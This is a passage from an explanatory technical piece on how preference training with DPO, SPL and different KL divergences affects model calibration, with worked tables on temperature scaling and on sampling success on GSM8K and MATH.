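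The optimal SPL policy is the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/η and rescaled. The ratio η/β thus acts as a temperature on whole answers, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature.

One study tested calibration on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B with either DPO or SPL on about 200,000 preference pairs, with β fixed at 0.1, and used the normalised probabilities of the four option letters as confidence. DPO made calibration significantly worse than in the SFT model. Raising SPL's global temperature consistently reduced ECE, and the SPL models soon became better calibrated than the SFT model, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

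SPL achieved this without changing the direction of KL. Its objective is equivalent to one with a reverse-KL penalty of strength η towards a flattened version of the reference model, with probabilities proportional to π_ref^(β/η). Raising the global temperature from 1 to 2 therefore both doubles the penalty strength and flattens the reference. Training with ordinary DPO at β = 0.2 would show how much of the improvement comes from the stronger penalty alone.

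The theory behind SPL concerns calibration to people's preferences, while the experiment measures calibration on factual questions. When η is 1, the policy matches people's preferences, weighted by the reference model. If 60 per cent of people prefer a false answer, such a policy can give that answer a probability of 60 per cent. Less extreme probabilities could plausibly improve calibration on factual questions, but matching preferences does not guarantee an improvement.

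Slocum and colleagues also trained f-DPO policies with seven alpha-divergences, from reverse to forward KL. They used these policies only in their diversity experiment, so they did not compare the calibration effects of SPL and of changing the divergence.

### Does temperature scaling remove the difference?

Some of these improvements might be possible without changing the training. When an answer is a single token, such as an option letter, applying a temperature to the whole answer is the same as applying an ordinary token-level temperature. The optimal SPL policy then gives the same probabilities as the optimal DPO policy at a temperature of η/β. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that token-level temperature works well for multiple-choice answers, but their calibration test compares SPL only with the SFT model and ordinary DPO.

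Temperature cannot change which letter is most probable, so it cannot improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions scored by that letter. SPL models with a global temperature slightly above 1 were both more accurate and better calibrated than DPO models. If the accuracy gain is reliable, it must come from training.

The shape of each optimum determines whether temperature scaling can also remove the differences between divergences. The table gives the first answer's probability before and after scaling for three hypothetical pairs of answers, in which 62, 73 and 88 per cent of people prefer the first answer. The reference model is again neutral and β is again 0.1.

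| Share who prefer the answer | Reverse KL | Reverse KL, temperature 10 | Forward KL | Forward KL, temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.2% | 99.3% | 62.2% | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| 73.1% | 99.995% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| 88.1% | over 99.9999% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 77.4% |

Before temperature scaling, reverse KL is more overconfident than forward KL on every pair. A temperature of 10 then calibrates reverse KL perfectly, because its log-odds are the reward difference divided by β, and the temperature reverses that division. Forward KL compresses large reward differences more than small ones, so no single temperature can calibrate all three pairs. If a temperature of 3 corrects the middle pair, the forward KL policy is still overconfident on the first and becomes underconfident on the third.

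The choice of divergence can therefore affect calibration even after temperature scaling. In this example, forward KL is better calibrated before scaling, and reverse KL is better calibrated after it. The calculation assumes that both policies reached their optimum and that the reference model was neutral. A real policy may finish training with probabilities well below 99.9999 per cent, and a single temperature may then not fit it either.

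An experimenter can fit a separate temperature for each policy on one set of questions, usually by minimising log loss, and then compare the policies on another set. If their scores become equal, the divergences differed only in how sharp they made the probabilities. Any remaining difference could come from the shape of the optimum, from accuracy or from incomplete training. The Brier score and AUROC can help separate these causes.

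Token-level temperature is a less reliable control for long answers because it can damage the text. Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from DPO and SPL models on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Model | GSM8K, hard problems | MATH, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 48.8% | 28.0% |
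| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% |

A small increase in DPO's temperature helped, but a slightly larger one reduced its success rate on GSM8K by more than half. SPL lost much less at a temperature of 1.2. With min-p sampling added, which removes tokens much less probable than the most probable one, DPO did best on GSM8K and SPL did best on MATH. A higher temperature could also lower both confidence and accuracy in a calibration test based on agreement among long answers, so such a test should report both at each temperature.

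Methods other than temperature scaling can also repair calibration after training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* uses further fine-tuning, because many developers don't have the version of the model from before preference training. It uses an accuracy threshold and upper and lower bounds on ECE to separate models whose calibration can be restored without losing performance from those whose calibration cannot. Most preference-trained models are in the first group. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* instead uses the pretrained model to correct the post-trained one. With all four of its prompt templates, this worked better than the alternatives it tested. If such repairs worked equally well after training with any divergence, developers could choose the divergence for its effects on reward and diversity and correct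 the calibration afterwards.
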